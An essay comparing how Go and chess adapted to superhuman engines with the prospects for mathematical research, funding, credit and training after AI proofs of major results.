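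De Toffoli and Duede call "keep playing" an "unnecessary retreat" for mathematics, because people who take this position accept that machines have won and ask only to be allowed to enjoy themselves. They would rather reject the idea that mathematics is a game someone can win. Mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant subjects, teach and maintain a community, and certifying one more theorem accomplishes none of this. Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, similarly sees little sense in asking whether people or machines are better at mathematics. He admits that AI can find proofs that would have escaped him. What he loves about the job is discovering, in conversation with a colleague, that one idea might explain two seemingly unrelated problems.

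This is a fair description of what mathematicians do, though it understates how competitive they have been. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), Italian mathematicians in the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret to win the next duel.

The reply is also weaker as a forecast. Haggstrom discusses an essay by Fernando Borretti on the jobs people propose for future mathematicians: directing the AI, teaching its results, learning from it, or deciding which results matter. Borretti found no convincing reason why AI wouldn't become better at those too, and Haggstrom thinks he is probably right. If so, mathematicians may need the argument that De Toffoli and Duede want to give up, because the pleasure of working something out doesn't depend on what a machine can do.

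### A fixed goal and chosen questions

The goal in Go never changes. Dean explains that the rules are exact and the only reward comes at the end, so the technical problem was the number of possible games. With about 250 choices at each of 150 moves, there are 250¹⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁶⁰. Because each game has a clear result, AlphaGo could also train by playing against itself. Its policy network won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an older Go program, when it had only learned to imitate people, and 85 percent after more than a million games against earlier versions of itself.

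A formal statement gives AI a target similar to a win in Go, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. The comparison is close for the most famous AI results of 2026, which all settled questions that people had already stated precisely.

The comparison with Go is much weaker when mathematicians are deciding what to work on. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) points out that mathematicians have several goals and have long used some as proxies for others. Tao had made much the same point at the July congress. Go players also have other goals, but they can tell who won a game without agreeing on those goals.

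Scott Aaronson introduced Braverman's essay as being about a final stronghold, where people impose their will about which mathematics is interesting. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually become better even at formulating and ranking questions. But whether a ranking is better depends on whom it is for. A model might predict which question will lead to the most theorems, and people could still reasonably prefer another. They would lose the freedom to act on such preferences only if funders stopped caring about them.

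There is also a limit to how well Go can be played. Morse is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than about 14 points, which would leave engines little room to improve. Mathematics has no similar limit, so mathematicians cannot expect AI progress to level off and give them time to catch up.

### Scoring a move and digesting a proof

A Go player can check KataGo's evaluation of a move by trying another move and comparing the scores. Lean shows mathematicians that every step of Alpöge's Riemann proof is valid, but not which steps matter or what would happen if one were removed.

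Language models have one advantage over KataGo, because a mathematician can ask them questions in ordinary words, while KataGo only gives numbers and moves. Rubinstein used language models to help with his guide to part of the Riemann proof. But a model's explanation may be wrong, and Lean cannot check whether it is a good one.

Go players still don't fully understand their engines. *Article*, a forum post by towforce (2026), quotes an MIT Technology Review feature that says even top professionals do not understand all of AI's moves. One of them said, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension." Morse recounts that KataGo's creator, David Wu, found that its network learns a hexagonal kind of symmetry, even though a Go board is a square grid. Although anyone can download KataGo and inspect it, people still don't really know how it judges a position.

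Go players can accept an unexplained move because it may still help them win, but in mathematics people often want the explanation itself. Lee Sedol also wanted more than wins. The same forum post quotes him as saying that if you copy your moves from an answer key, "that's no longer art".

Dahlgren is more hopeful in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, using the example of the chess engine Stockfish to argue that AI solutions may still seem well motivated to people. The Jacobian counterexample supports this, since Tao could explain within two days where such a map might come from. The Riemann proof does not support it yet.

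### Free engines and internal models

Go players had to wait for a strong engine, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. Today anyone can use KataGo, and Morse says 52 people have contributed to its code.

Companies own the strongest mathematical models, and Understanding AI reported in August that unreleased models had produced several of the year's best-known results. But public models are often good enough for serious work, as Price and Barreto showed with the Erdős problems.

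So the gap may turn out to be a delay, as it was in Go, but a delay matters more in mathematics. A Go player who gets a strong engine a year late can still study every game it plays and use the same openings. If a company tries its new model on 4,000 open problems before releasing it, the public gets a useful tool but has fewer open problems left to use it on. Cost is another difference, since KataGo runs on a home computer and an effort like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes does not.

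### Spectators and funders

Haggstrom's main argument is about money. Chess exists because people like to play and watch it. A club player who let a computer choose the moves would miss the point of joining a club. Engines play far better than grandmasters, but spectators still prefer to see how one grandmaster reacts when another unexpectedly sacrifices a pawn.

He thinks society pays for mathematics mainly because it is useful. People crossing a bridge want it to hold, and don't much care who or what did the calculations. If AI does better mathematics for less money, there is little reason to pay people to do it. He also doesn't expect taxpayers to support mathematics as an art. Opera already struggles to justify its subsidies, and its audience is huge compared with that of a proof only a few specialists can appreciate.

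The comparison is also uncomfortable because few people earn a good living from chess. Haggstrom repeats a common estimate that fewer than a hundred players earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees, and that several thousand more get by with coaching and writing. Many times more people earn a good living from mathematics. If mathematics recovered as chess did, it could have a devoted following and still lose most of its jobs.

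This argument is strong for applied research, but universities also pay mathematicians to teach. Etingof and Gerovitch note that universities still teach in person even though students have had excellent lectures and textbooks online for years. Some posts also depend on gifts for academic mathematics, which universities generally cannot spend on anything else. These are good reasons to expect any decline to be slow rather than sudden, but not to expect the amount of research to stay the same.

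Windows on Theory points out that salaried research is only one of the ways mathematicians have supported themselves. Galileo had the Medicis as patrons, Fermat practised law and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. These examples may not be very reassuring to someone finishing a doctorate in 2026.

Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society* (2026) reports that Po-Shen Loh, a former coach of the US Olympiad team, wants every profession to explain what it does for other people. In the Chinese version of the interview, he said that mathematicians cannot claim support just because they are cleverer than everyone else, since AI may now be cleverer than they are. Go professionals have never needed to explain to the public what they do for other people. They need sponsors and spectators, and Shin's match against KataGo attracted both.

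### Human rivals and mixed teams

A Go tournament can keep its players away from engines for a few hours. Mathematical research takes months and happens mostly in private, so it is more like correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move. Correspondence chess organisers allowed players to consult engines because they could not prevent it.

Haggstrom describes the 2022 world championship, in which 17 players each played all the others, for a total of 136 games. One player died during the event, and the organisers awarded his ten unfinished games to his opponents. The other 126 games were all draws. Those ten opponents therefore finished with 8.5 points each, from one win and 15 draws, and the other six players finished with 8, from 16 draws. The ten shared the title only because they had not finished their games against the player who died.

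When two chess players use equally good engines, the help cancels out and they tend to draw, but two mathematicians with the same model can both prove something new. It is now hard in both fields to judge people's ability from their results, whether a game or a theorem in a paper, which is why hiring committees in mathematics want to question candidates about their work.

Many mathematicians expect to work in teams with AI, but the precedent from chess is discouraging. In centaur chess, each player teamed up with a computer, and Haggstrom says this form died out in the late 2010s. The human partner has more to do in mathematics, since someone has to choose the problem and may notice a useful connection. But there is no agreed way to divide the credit for such work, including the Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude produced together.

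### Studying the machine's work

The most obvious lesson from Go is to study what the machine does. Professional openings improved after players could consult an engine themselves, which is some evidence for the advice, but it did not work equally well for everyone. tuesdaybornwhale knows particular players who have clearly learned from AI, and is still trying to work out how they differ from other players. Morse adds that in games against people, top players generally no longer use most of what they learn from playing against AI.

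Mathematicians have less reason than Go professionals to learn from AI, because they can use it whenever they work, while a Go professional eventually has to play without the engine. Mathematicians may also talk to each other less. Haggstrom regrets that chess players now go over their games together less often, because many prefer to check the computer's analysis. A similar change in mathematics would be a real loss for someone like Peyré, who finds his best ideas by talking to colleagues.

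The lesson from Go holds for mathematics if people who study AI proofs become better at problems the model has not solved for them. An experiment could test this by giving one group of graduate students an AI proof and a model to question, giving another group a good textbook chapter on the same subject, and asking both to work on a related problem without AI a month later. Over a longer period, it would also be good evidence if specialists used the main idea of Alpöge's proof in new arguments that they could explain at a blackboard.

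### Keeping some events for people

The experience of Go since AlphaGo strongly supports keeping human tournaments. Organisers ban phones, sponsors still pay, and people still watch. Mathematics already has a similar contest, the Olympiad. Loh told Yicai that he no longer remembers which of his students ranked first or second. In his view, the contests are valuable because they let young people who love thinking meet one another, which stronger machines do not change.

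AI is harder to keep out of mathematical research. Windows on Theory describes a proposal by a mathematician called Weinreich for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Departments would restrict students' use of AI, reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid it and give more weight to AI-free papers in tenure decisions. Windows on Theory asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that someone else proved with AI. If it could not, then even after an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist who avoided AI would have to keep writing "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" for the rest of their career. The post also notes that chess flourishes even though its players constantly study with engines.

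Go and chess players may train with AI but not use it during games, which looks like the more workable rule. Mathematicians could apply it to oral examinations, blackboard talks and contests, where someone can watch, but not easily to papers. The rule will have worked if students keep entering contests and if committees that hire on the strength of a talk or an interview choose people who later do good work. If an AI-free journal or hiring scheme appears, the people running it will need to show that they can catch cheating, which Go organisers have struggled to do even with a record of every move.

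### Protecting the training of the young

Go is less helpful for judging what happens to people who learn with AI from the start. Morse, who learned without strong engines, thinks weaker players can ignore AI and enjoy the game, but that is one teacher's opinion. The younger professionals who gained most from engines had already learned to play well, so their experience does not show what happens to a child who starts with an engine.

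Poor training would do more harm in mathematics than in Go, where a generation of weak players would disappoint fans. Mathematicians who could not read a proof would struggle to tell whether a formal statement meant what its author intended. Daniel Litt fears a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The small, tractable problems that supervisors used to give doctoral students are also the ones that AI can now solve most easily.

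Etingof and Gerovitch want students to learn both with AI and without it. That seems sensible, though nobody knows the right mixture. Departments could find out by giving each year's students comparable oral or written examinations without AI, and by comparing courses that allow it with courses that do not. The number of doctoral students matters too, since a department that cannot afford them will learn little about how to train them. But that number is a poor measure of the effect of AI. In June, before most of the famous AI results had appeared, Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* put the number of mathematics PhDs lost in the United States this year at 200, so something else must have caused much or all of that loss.

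### Expecting uneven gains

Go's record supports the expectation that some people will gain more than others, but it does not settle whether the strongest players gain most.

Strogatz imagines millions of people without specialist training making mathematical discoveries, and Liam Price has already co-authored a paper with Tao. But Price needed experts to check his proofs, and someone who works at an AI company may get a better model months before he does. Go amateurs don't face that delay, because they can run the same version of KataGo as Shin.

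Measuring who gains would require counting the people behind AI-assisted results that specialists have accepted and understood, by employer, country and career stage. A count of submissions would mostly show who has time to run the models. The STOC committee could provide a useful first measurement by reporting how many of its accepted papers came from newcomers and how many from authors with access to unreleased models.
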